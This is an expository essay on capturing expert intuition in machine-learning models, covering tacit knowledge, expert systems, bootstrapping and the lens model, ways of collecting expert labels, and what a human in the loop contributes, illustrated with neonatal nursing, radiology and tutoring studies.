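# Learning Expert Intuition from Curated Data, and When a Human in the Loop Helps

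## Expert intuition, curated data and the human in the loop

Expert intuition is fast judgement based on patterns that the expert has learned from experience but cannot fully put into words. In a well-known study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter looked at nurses in neonatal intensive care, which treats premature and very sick newborns. The nurses could pick out infants with a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the researchers identified the signs the nurses relied on by asking them about particular incidents. Some of these signs had not yet been described in any nursing or medical publication, and some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

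Part of the difficulty is that often no single sign is conclusive. In necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel, the early signs can look like those of an underdeveloped digestive system. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) explains that the nurse has to be alert to cues that may mean little in isolation but suggest trouble when they occur together. A nurse asked what she saw might therefore have no striking sign to report.

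A hospital that wanted a computer to help make this judgement could collect the nurses' verdicts on many infants and fit a model to them, since asking the nurses for their rule would not be enough. Curated data are examples that an expert has selected, described or labelled, rather than data gathered in bulk. The hospital would also have to decide how much of the judgement to leave to a nurse once the model was running on the ward.

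### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is the usual name for knowledge that a person shows in action but cannot fully state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who worked out the idea in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps her balance through a complicated pattern of muscular acts, but she may not know what they are, or may be wrong about them. She relies on them while attending to the ride as a whole. If she turned her full attention to the separate movements, her performance would fail, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

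According to Polanyi, recognition works the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, but any description they can give of it also fits millions of others. He compared this to how doctors recognise a disease and naturalists recognise a species, and observed that students learn both skills by practising under a teacher and cannot learn them from books alone.

He added that tacit knowledge can be conscious and that some of it can later be identified, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, though he could not say by what principles he stays upright. A motion study may identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but the skilled person could perform them before anyone had identified them. The neonatal nurses fit this description well, since patiently questioning them recovered many of their cues.

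Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and artificial intelligence, gave a plainer account of the mechanism. In his *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), a gourmet cook in Singapore tells a friend how long to leave a dish in the oven, then says she has no systematic rules for such things and just uses her intuition. Simon took this as a fair summary of the research. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concluded. The cook cannot list her cues, just as nobody can list the features by which they recognise a friend, because people are aware of having recognised something but have no access to the process of recognition.

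Simon's account usefully demystifies intuition, but it is not settled. Simon and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagree over whether intuition is holistic or can be broken into parts, and Gobet, a psychologist of expertise, finds empirical weaknesses in both theories. Someone training a model can mostly leave that dispute open, because on either view an expert's verdicts are easier to get than the reasons behind them. In Kahneman and Klein's view, whether those verdicts deserve copying depends on how predictable the expert's field is and how much chance the expert has had to learn it.

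### The shortage of rules in expert systems

Simon himself thought that rules of the form "if these cues are present, then take this action" could reproduce recognition. That was also the working assumption behind expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and apply them to new cases. MYCIN, a well-known example, covered the diagnosis and treatment of infectious diseases. To build such a system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist at length and turned the answers into rules.

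Drawing out an expert's knowledge could go quickly when the task was narrow. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Its 55 rules came from 100 carefully chosen cases and less than 50 hours with one expert. On 150 further cases, its diagnoses agreed with the expert's roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. No medical textbook of the time recorded those rules. Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that a second person had to work through many specific problems to bring the knowledge out.

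Interviews worked less well for harder tasks. Quinlan, a pioneer of machine learning, estimated in 1986 that they typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or even thousands. More interviewers might have made up the shortfall, but they could not have solved a problem that Michie (1985) reported in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. At his laboratory in Edinburgh, he and his colleagues had tested whether experts remain equally able to state their rules as the task grows more complex, and found that they do not. The more complex the skill, the larger the part of it that even the expert cannot put into words, and this "dark area" begins surprisingly early. Michie estimated that no more than about ten expert systems were then making money.

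Hand-written rules also often failed to specify the limits of the knowledge they contained, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* about systems like MYCIN. A rule fires whenever its conditions match, even if the case is unusual in a way that a specialist might notice.

### Learning from labelled examples

Michie's solution started from the observation that experts train apprentices mostly by presenting a well-chosen series of examples, rather than by reciting the rules of the craft. A program that can learn from examples can take the apprentice's place.

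Each training example consists of a description of a case and a label, which is the answer for that case. In the neonatal ward, the description might be an infant's heart rate, temperature, skin colour and feeding record, and the label might be the nurse's verdict, "infected" or "not infected". A model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns descriptions into answers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on cases it was not trained on, because a model that had only memorised its examples would also match their labels.

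A neural network is a model of this kind, built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With two inputs the formula is

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for two signs in an infant, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both weights at 1 and the constant b at −1, the unit gives 1 when both signs are present and 0 otherwise. It responds to a pair of signs that mean nothing on their own, which is the kind of pattern Miletello describes. A network has thousands to billions of weights, arranged in layers. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, so later layers can respond to combinations of combinations.

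These weights usually start at random, so the first answers are worthless. For each batch of examples, the training program measures the gap between answers and labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows it. If the nurse's labels depend on two signs occurring together, then after enough repetitions the network can end up with weights that respond to the pair, even if she never mentioned it or was never aware of it.

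An early test compared the two routes on soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, stated his rules for 19 diseases, and a program that applied them diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly. Another program learned its rules from 307 labelled cases and got all but one of the 376 right. Jacobsen then revised his rules with the computer's help and reached 93%. Michie reports that Jacobsen afterwards adopted the machine's rules for his own reference. Because the labels were confirmed diagnoses, the program learned to recognise the diseases, but not necessarily to judge as Jacobsen did.

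The difference between predicting an expert's judgements and predicting actual outcomes is easy to miss, and it matters throughout this subject. Michie mentions a student, Helmut Braun, who built two versions of a forecaster for the Dow Jones share index. He trained one on a professional forecaster's past predictions and the other on the index's actual movements. Only the first is a model of the judge, which is a model fitted to predict an expert's judgements.

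A recent example comes from breast screening. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 specialist readers 200 mammograms for half a second each. As a group, the readers rated images of women with cancer as more abnormal than images of healthy women. There was a similar but small effect for earlier images of women who later developed cancer, even though these images showed no visible sign of it. With no sign to describe, the readers could hardly have stated a rule for these ratings. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, nevertheless modelled such impressions. They averaged half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers and trained a model to predict them from 130 measurements of each image's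 brightness and texture.

When shown one image from the highest-rated quarter and one from the lowest, the model picked the higher-rated image about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the middle half of the images made the task easier than it would be in practice. The model predicts the first impression, which may be wrong about the cancer.

Learning from examples therefore still requires an expert, even though nobody has to state a rule. Michie found that experts who could not articulate their rules could easily say which measurements were relevant. A neural network needs less of this help because it can work directly from the pixels of an image, but someone still has to choose the cases and label them. The labels also omit the expert's reasoning. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that similar actions can come from different reasoning,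 so a model of what experts do may miss how they think. Her argument is conceptual and not backed by data, but it matters in practice because two formulas can agree on every training example and still give different answers for the next patient.

### Where a person can stand

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to people who do very different jobs, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

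In the narrow sense, a human in the loop is someone who supplies, approves or can change individual decisions. A nurse who sees the model's warning about an infant and decides whether to call a doctor fits this definition. A nurse who labels old records, or corrects labels that look wrong, does not, because she supplies training data that shapes the model's future behaviour and has no say over the infant now in the cot. A senior nurse or safety officer who tracks missed infections from month to month, and can have the model changed or switched off, is also outside the loop in this sense, because she supervises the system as a whole and may never look at a single case.

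The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of some systems, and developers often offer "a human in the loop" as reassurance. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this phrase frequently hides what the person does, and they advise readers to ask first whether the human is involved in the learning or in the decisions. They accept that people who give feedback during training form a real loop, but point out that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". Careful labelling of the training data therefore does not ensure that anyone will check the model's decisions.

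One person can hold more than one of these positions. A nurse who corrects a warning changes a decision, and if the hospital later retrains the model on her correction, she has also supplied a label.

### Validity and robustness

Validity is how well decisions match the outcome or quality they are meant to track. (Kahneman and Klein use the word differently, to mean how reliably the cues in an environment indicate what is going on.) Robustness is how well decisions hold up when cases differ from the training data or when the model fails.

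A model can make valid decisions without being robust. Suppose a hospital trains a model that accurately detects infection on its adult wards, then uses it in the neonatal unit, where a few of the signs run the other way. The unchanged model now treats some signs of infection as evidence against it, so its performance drops. Conversely, a program that flips a coin for each patient is robust but not valid. It performs about the same in any ward and any year, but it is useless because it catches only about half the infections and raises a false alarm for about half the healthy patients.

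A good score on familiar cases is thus no evidence of how well a model will handle unfamiliar ones. The same is true of a person working with the model, who might improve accuracy on ordinary days, or might add nothing then but be valuable when a sensor comes loose.

The first question is how a model can learn an expert's judgement from labels, comparisons or actions, and how to tell whether it has. The second is when a person who shares in the model's decisions makes them more accurate, or safer when conditions change, and when that person makes them worse. Across more than a hundred studies that Wilson and colleagues cite, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

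The questions belong together because the person whose judgement trained the model is often the one asked to check it. If a nurse regularly overlooks one early form of infection, her labels mark those infants as healthy and the model learns to do the same. When she reviews its output, she sees nothing wrong, but their agreement isn't independent evidence because the model learned from her labels. She is much better able to catch an error caused by a loose sensor, because she can look at the infant and the model cannot. The value of her review depends on which kind of error is more common, and finding that out requires a reference answer that comes from neither her nor the model, such as a later blood test.

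## Deciding whether an expert's judgement is worth copying

Before a hospital asks its nurses to label thousands of records for infection, it needs some reason to believe that their judgements are accurate, because a model copies an expert's mistakes along with the skill. The nurses' confidence is a poor guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could predict how each would do. He remained convinced even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill.

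### A regular environment and the chance to learn it

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started with opposing views of intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their minds and acted on it if it seemed to work. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They nevertheless agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular, meaning that signs the expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

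A fire commander meets both conditions. Burning buildings tend to give some sign before they collapse, and a commander attends many fires and sees how they end. The neonatal nurses also meet both conditions, since infections have early signs and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse was right. Stock pickers lack a regular environment. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Long-range political forecasters have the same problem. Philip Tetlock, who studied their predictions over many years, found that highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A model would learn very little from the labels of stock pickers or political forecasters, however many a project collected.

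An environment can be regular and still involve a lot of chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more money over time, so skill can develop. Misleading feedback does more damage than chance. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out and his hunches kept coming true. A model trained on his predictions would have scored very well against the ward's records.

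Even accurate feedback may teach less than one would expect. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled experiments in which people practised a prediction task for about a hundred trials on average. People improved, but there was no evidence that learning the outcome of each trial helped. Explaining how the signs related to the outcome did help them use the signs better. This is a reason not to accept years of service as proof of skill, though it doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, because a hundred trials is much less than a career.

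Job titles are not much better as a guide to expertise. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters forecast temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal. A hospital should therefore check whether its nurses can recognise early infection in newborns, even if they are good nurses overall.

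### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. By 2000, Grove and colleagues had pooled 136 such studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was better in 63 of these studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

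These results are limited evidence against expert judgement, because most of the tasks were noisy or very complex. The formulas were often wrong too, just less often. When every sign is weak, a statistical analysis is more likely than a person to find the useful ones, and a formula then applies them the same way to every case. Kahneman and Klein knew of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a strong, reliable sign that the formula used. They add that formulas also do better when a task is almost perfectly predictable, but only because people's attention lapses.

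In medicine, some of the difference between doctors and diagnostic rules may come from caution rather than skill. A doctor who treats every doubtful case as positive will miss fewer patients than a stricter rule but raise more false alarms. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences mainly to the threshold for calling a case positive. If that is right, the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

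Experts can predict outcomes less well than a simple formula. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports an example from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same people as students, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 means no such relationship. A formula fitted to three facts about each applicant (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the college) reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. Putting the three facts on a common scale and adding them up reached 0.48.

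The committee's correlation of 0.19 is uncertain because it rests on only 23 students. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56. The faculty could also rate only the applicants the committee had admitted, which tends to shrink the figure. Still, the direction agrees with the larger body of studies.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored individual features of each biopsy, then rated the disease's overall severity. Their overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their feature scores did predict survival. It can therefore be worth copying an expert's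 scores for individual features even when the expert's overall ratings are poor.

Defenders of expert judgement reply that an expert can see rare facts that the formula omits. In the standard example, which Meehl himself supplied, a formula predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can do better. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues". Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, accept that an expert who spots one should beat the formula on that case. They doubt that this happens often enough to matter on average, because such cues are rare by definition and people tend to see them where there are none. If one case in a hundred contains a decisive rare fact but the expert makes an exception for ten, most of those exceptions will be mistakes.

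Both sides have a point, and the balance depends on how much harm a missed broken leg does. Such cases are also hard to learn by copying the expert, because a fact that turns up once in a thousand cases will hardly appear in the training data, and the form that describes each case may have no field for it. A model trained on the expert's labels therefore learns least about the cases in which the expert may be most valuable.

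### The lens model

Psychologists have a way to separate the part of an expert's accuracy that a simple formula can reproduce from the part that it cannot. In the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, the judge and the outcome both depend on the same cues, such as an infant's temperature and heart rate. A researcher fits two linear models, which are weighted sums of the cues. One predicts the outcome and the other is a model of the judge. An equation then connects them:

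r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

Every letter in it stands for a correlation.

- r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes, or how accurate the judge is.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is low when the cues carry little information, whoever is judging.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts those verdicts. Researchers usually read it as consistency, although it also falls when the judge steadily follows a rule that no weighted sum can express.
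- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues about the right relative importance.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave over. It is positive if the judge tends to go above the judge's own formula in the cases where the outcome also turns out higher than the cues suggest.

The two square roots measure how large those leftovers are.

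If a judge has Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0.1, the first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. The square roots are about 0.714 and 0.6, so the second part is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.043. Adding the two parts gives a correlation of about 0.55 between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes.

If we replace the judge with the weighted sum that predicts the judge's verdicts, Rₛ becomes 1, because the sum applies the same weights every time. The second part of the equation is then zero, which leaves an accuracy of G·Rₑ = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The weighted sum is more accurate than the judge, even though it was built without any data on outcomes.

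To beat the copy, the judge would need the second part to add more than 0.63 − 0.504 = 0.126. That requires a C above 0.126 ÷ (0.714 × 0.6), or about 0.29.

Any tacit skill that the weighted sum misses would appear in C. For example, a nurse might respond to a combination of two signs, whereas a plain weighted sum gives each sign its points regardless of the other. If the combination does indicate infection, her departures from her own formula will tend to be right and C will be positive. A neural network could still learn this skill from her labels, and some networks outperform the people they learned from. She might also notice something that nobody records, such as how an infant feels when she lifts it. That would also raise C, but no model could learn it from the records.

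C measures only the useful judgement left after the fitted weights are accounted for, so an expert with a low C may still have tacit knowledge. The nurse may be unable to say how much importance she gives to skin colour, but the fitted weight recovers it.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Replacing judges with models of their own judgement is called bootstrapping. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed it for situations without good records of outcomes. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who assesses callers but only occasionally learns what happened to them. Such a judge has learned something from experience but also gets bored, tired and distracted, so gives different answers to identical cases. Fitting a formula to many of the judge's answers averages out these random errors. Where good outcome records exist, Goldberg recommended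 fitting the formula directly to the outcomes.

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from personality test scores, whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. The typical psychologist's judgements correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the predictions of the typical model of a psychologist correlated 0.31. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 models beat the psychologists they were based on. The result also held when Goldberg built the models on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

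The lens model accounts for this well. With Goldberg's average values, the typical psychologist would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match the model, but the actual C was 0.08. Goldberg also averaged the judgements of all 29 psychologists for each patient. This average reached 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.33 reached by a model of it. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, and it kept any useful judgement that the weighted sum would have discarded. A project that can afford several experts per case may therefore get more from averaging their labels than from modelling one of them.

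Later work mostly supports this. Dawes found the same effect in his admissions data in 1971, and in a study at the University of Illinois, every judge who predicted students' grades did worse than a model of that judge. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. It has also worked outside psychology. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) mentions three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

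In 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. He rescaled them, rebuilt the models, and found that 72% of the new models beat the officers they were based on. Whether a model beats the expert it copies can therefore depend on how the inputs are prepared.

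Karelaia and Hogarth gathered the largest collection of evidence, with lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008). The average judge reached 0.55 and the average model of a judge 0.64, almost the same as in the worked example. However, most of the people in these studies were novices, and the results change with expertise.

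| Judges | Tasks | Accuracy (r) | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Lead of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The model's lead almost disappears for experts. The experts were no more accurate than the novices, but their tasks were different and somewhat less predictable, so the two groups' accuracy cannot be compared fairly. C is more informative, at 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts' judgements include elements that a linear model cannot capture. C was also higher in tasks where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, which suggests that they used information the researchers had left out of their formulas.

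These averages have weaknesses. Only 27 tasks involved experts, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that they calculated the models' accuracy from the equation rather than testing each model on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error, which may have distorted their results. The claim that the model beats the judge is therefore well supported for novices and for some professional tasks with numerical cues, but much less certain for skilled experts who gather their own information.

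An expert can also be very easy to outperform. Yu and Kuncel studied 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined the scores into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel drew seven positive weights at random, applied the same weights to every candidate's scores, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of three groups of candidates. The random formulas predicted later job performance better than the psychologists in 77% of the runs in one group and in all of the runs in the other two. The psychologists' ratings had correlations with performance between 0.13 and 0.17, while the random formulas had average correlations between 0.18 and 0.34.

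When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for every candidate, the advantage disappeared and the psychologists usually won, so it had come from consistency. The psychologists lost to consistent random weights even though they may have had extra information, such as résumés and impressions from meeting the candidates.

If arbitrary weights with the right signs can beat an expert, then a bootstrapping model that beats the expert it was fitted to may not have captured anything special about that expert's judgement. It may succeed because it is consistent and uses well-chosen cues. A better test would compare the model with a plain sum of the same cues.

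### Checks before collecting data

A small trial can largely settle whether an expert's judgement is worth copying before anyone pays for thousands of labels. It needs a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, and several experts to judge them without seeing those outcomes.

The expert should rate some cases twice, far enough apart not to recognise them. Suppose a nurse rates each infant's risk of infection, and her two sets of ratings correlate 0.64. If the differences between the sets are random, no model can correlate more than 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with either set, because the rest is noise. A weighted sum that correlates 0.8 with her ratings (Rₛ = 0.8) would already capture everything stable in her judgement. But if her two sets correlate 0.95, the same weighted sum misses something she does reliably, and a more flexible model might learn it. Goldberg reports that for many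 clinical tasks, a weighted sum predicts judges about as well as their own consistency allows.

Repeating cases cannot show whether the stable part of an expert's judgement is any good, since a person can be consistently wrong. Researchers who study experts in the field mostly identify them by asking their colleagues, which is a reasonable way to separate strong practitioners from weak ones but does not measure accuracy. Having several experts judge the same cases is more informative. Goldberg's most accurate psychologist scored 0.39 and the least accurate 0.14 on the same patients. However, the best psychologist in one hospital's sample was often not the best in another's, so a short trial can easily pick the wrong expert. Averaging several experts' judgements is safer unless one expert is clearly and repeatedly ahead.

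Close agreement between experts is encouraging but may only mean that they trained at the same place. The comparison with outcomes matters most, and those outcomes must not depend on the experts' own actions, or the trial will repeat the typhoid doctor's mistake. The trial should also compare the experts with a plain sum of the cues. If the experts do worse than the sum, the hospital should find out why before it copies them. Averaging or modelling their judgements can correct random error, but a low G means that the experts weight the cues wrongly, and a model of them would repeat that error every time.

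The same cases give a rough estimate of C. With 200 cases, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.14, so a value as small as the 0.08 that Goldberg found can't be distinguished from zero. A C clearly above zero is the best sign that the experts know something a simple formula misses. The hospital should then ask them what they looked at in the cases where they departed from their formula and were right, because if they used information that nobody writes down, the hospital will have to start recording it before a model can learn from it.

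## Collecting expert judgement as data

Once a trial has shown that the nurses can recognise early infection, the hospital has to turn their skill into training examples. It must decide which cases to use, what to record about each one, what to ask the nurses, and what to do when their answers differ. Mistakes at this stage can be permanent. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a widely used mushroom dataset with labels from a field guide written by experts. The only labels are "edible" and "poisonous", and nobody kept a record of which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so a model trained on the dataset cannot learn where the experts were in doubt.

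### Choosing the cases

A random sample of past records contains few examples of anything rare. If 2 infants in 100 have an infection, a nurse who labels 1,000 records will see about 20 cases. Adding more records of infected infants helps the model learn the signs, but it will then predict infection too often unless its developers correct for the true rate. The hospital should therefore also set aside a purely random sample for testing.

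Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to ask them about the cases that will improve the model most. In active learning, a model trained on the first answers picks the next cases, usually those where its predictions are least certain. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) used this method to collect more than 5,000 answers from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The model's score for predicting the chemists' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 after 1,000 answers to over 0.74 after 5,000, and was still rising. But on a small set of answers kept out of training, the score levelled off at about 0.75 after three batches.

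Disagreement between existing models can also guide the choice before any expert has labelled a case. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models from different companies label the same material using written instructions. If pₖ is the share of models that choose label k, their disagreement is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, rescaled for convenience. It is zero when all the models agree and largest when their votes are evenly spread. The researchers used these scores to pick the labels whose instructions experts should revise, but they also gave some attention to labels with little disagreement, which was sensible because models can all make the same mistake.

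Both methods rely on models to flag difficult cases. A case that no model flags will not reach the expert, even if a nurse would have seen at once that something was wrong, so it is worth letting the nurses add cases that surprised them.

### Recording what the expert uses

A model learns little from an expert's label unless the accompanying record includes whatever the expert responded to. The record must also leave out anything that happened after the expert made the judgement. If an infant's record includes the antibiotics a doctor ordered after a nurse raised the alarm, a model can predict the nurse's judgement from the prescription without learning anything about the signs she noticed.

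Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, show how much a record of expert judgement can miss. For 11 months they followed radiology managers at a large American hospital who were assessing five AI tools. All five had scored as highly accurate in published tests but disappointed in the hospital's own trials. Looking for reasons, the managers found that one tool judged breast ultrasounds from two cropped images, with none of the patient's clinical details. For another tool, radiologists had judged mammograms without seeing the patients' earlier images. The developers wanted people and machine to have the same information, but in ordinary practice a radiologist who skipped the earlier images would be committing malpractice.

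Lebovitz and her co-authors distinguish an expert's verdict, the "know-what", from the "know-how" that produces it. Radiologists are often unsure, so they compare older scans, order a different kind of image, ask a colleague or call the patient back. The label is "benign" whether the radiologist was certain at a glance or needed two more scans. A model trained on such labels learns to give a verdict on every image, including those on which a radiologist would have wanted more evidence.

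This account is persuasive about what labels omit, but it does not establish that the omission caused the failures. It covers one hospital, whose radiologists sometimes followed different standards from the developers. The two breast tools were also trained on labels based largely on biopsies or later follow-up, so reliance on experts' verdicts cannot fully explain their failures.

Some of the missing practice is easy to collect. The form can offer "cannot tell yet" as an answer and ask how sure the nurse is and what she would check next. A model can then learn to predict when she would want another test, which may be more useful than a forced guess.

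### Forms of answer

A **label** is quick to give and easy to score, but it forces every case into a fixed set of categories. It also mixes how ill the nurse thinks the infant is with how ill an infant must be before she says "infected". A numerical rating preserves the degree of illness, but people use scales differently, and the cases they have just seen can shift their ratings.

A **comparison** avoids some of these problems. Choung and colleagues showed each chemist two molecules and asked which one to take forward, because they suspected that reference points had shifted in earlier studies that used rating scales. According to *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, the question was meant to prompt a quick, intuitive answer, which suits tacit knowledge well. A model can later turn thousands of these choices into a score for each molecule. However,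 comparisons don't give an absolute level. A nurse can say which of two infants looks sicker even when both are healthy, so someone still has to decide what score warrants a blood test.

A **demonstration** is a record of what the expert does, such as the reply a tutor writes to a pupil. It can capture timing, tone and wording that no list of categories would include. It doesn't show which parts of the action mattered or what the expert considered and rejected. Demonstrations also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes that experts rarely make.

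With a **correction**, the expert sees a proposed answer and accepts or changes it. This efficiently finds errors in existing data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from two public collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They often changed "no finding" to an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. But the proposed answer can sway the expert, and if it comes from a model, some of that model's errors will remain in the next model's training data.

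A **stated rule** is compact, and other people can read it, question it and learn from it, but it covers only what the expert can put into words.

### Stated rules against recorded replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find better rules in experts' behaviour than the experts could give in interviews. It used an existing dataset of 700 maths tutoring conversations with children in the first five grades of school. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake, and the dataset includes two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one written by an expert teacher.

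The dataset's creators had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options, such as "provide a hint". Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. One typical result had eight steps, which included acknowledging the pupil's effort before explaining anything and ending with encouragement.

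In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes using each set of rules. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the conversation rules scored 0.246 points higher on average than those based on the interview rules. GPT-4o also wrote a set of rules without seeing any conversations, and these did about as well as the interview rules. The experts' recorded replies therefore added something the model did not produce from its general knowledge.

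In the second experiment, the researchers gave the rules to people who had never tutored maths. Each participant replied to five mistakes, and the researchers compared these replies with the experts' replies, this time scoring only usefulness and caring.

| Guidance for the novices | Expert's lead over the novice (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Rules from interviews | 0.429 |
| Rules from recorded replies | −0.088 |

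The rules from recorded replies reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview rules did. The small negative figure is too uncertain to show that the novices did better than the experts.

Most of this improvement was in tone. Compared with the interview rules, the rules from recorded replies raised the novices' scores for caring by 0.818 points but made no clear difference to usefulness. The first experiment gave a similar result, with a clear gain in caring (0.448) and a smaller, uncertain gain in usefulness (0.170). When novices used the rules from recorded replies, about 60% of their replies began with an easily copied phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try".

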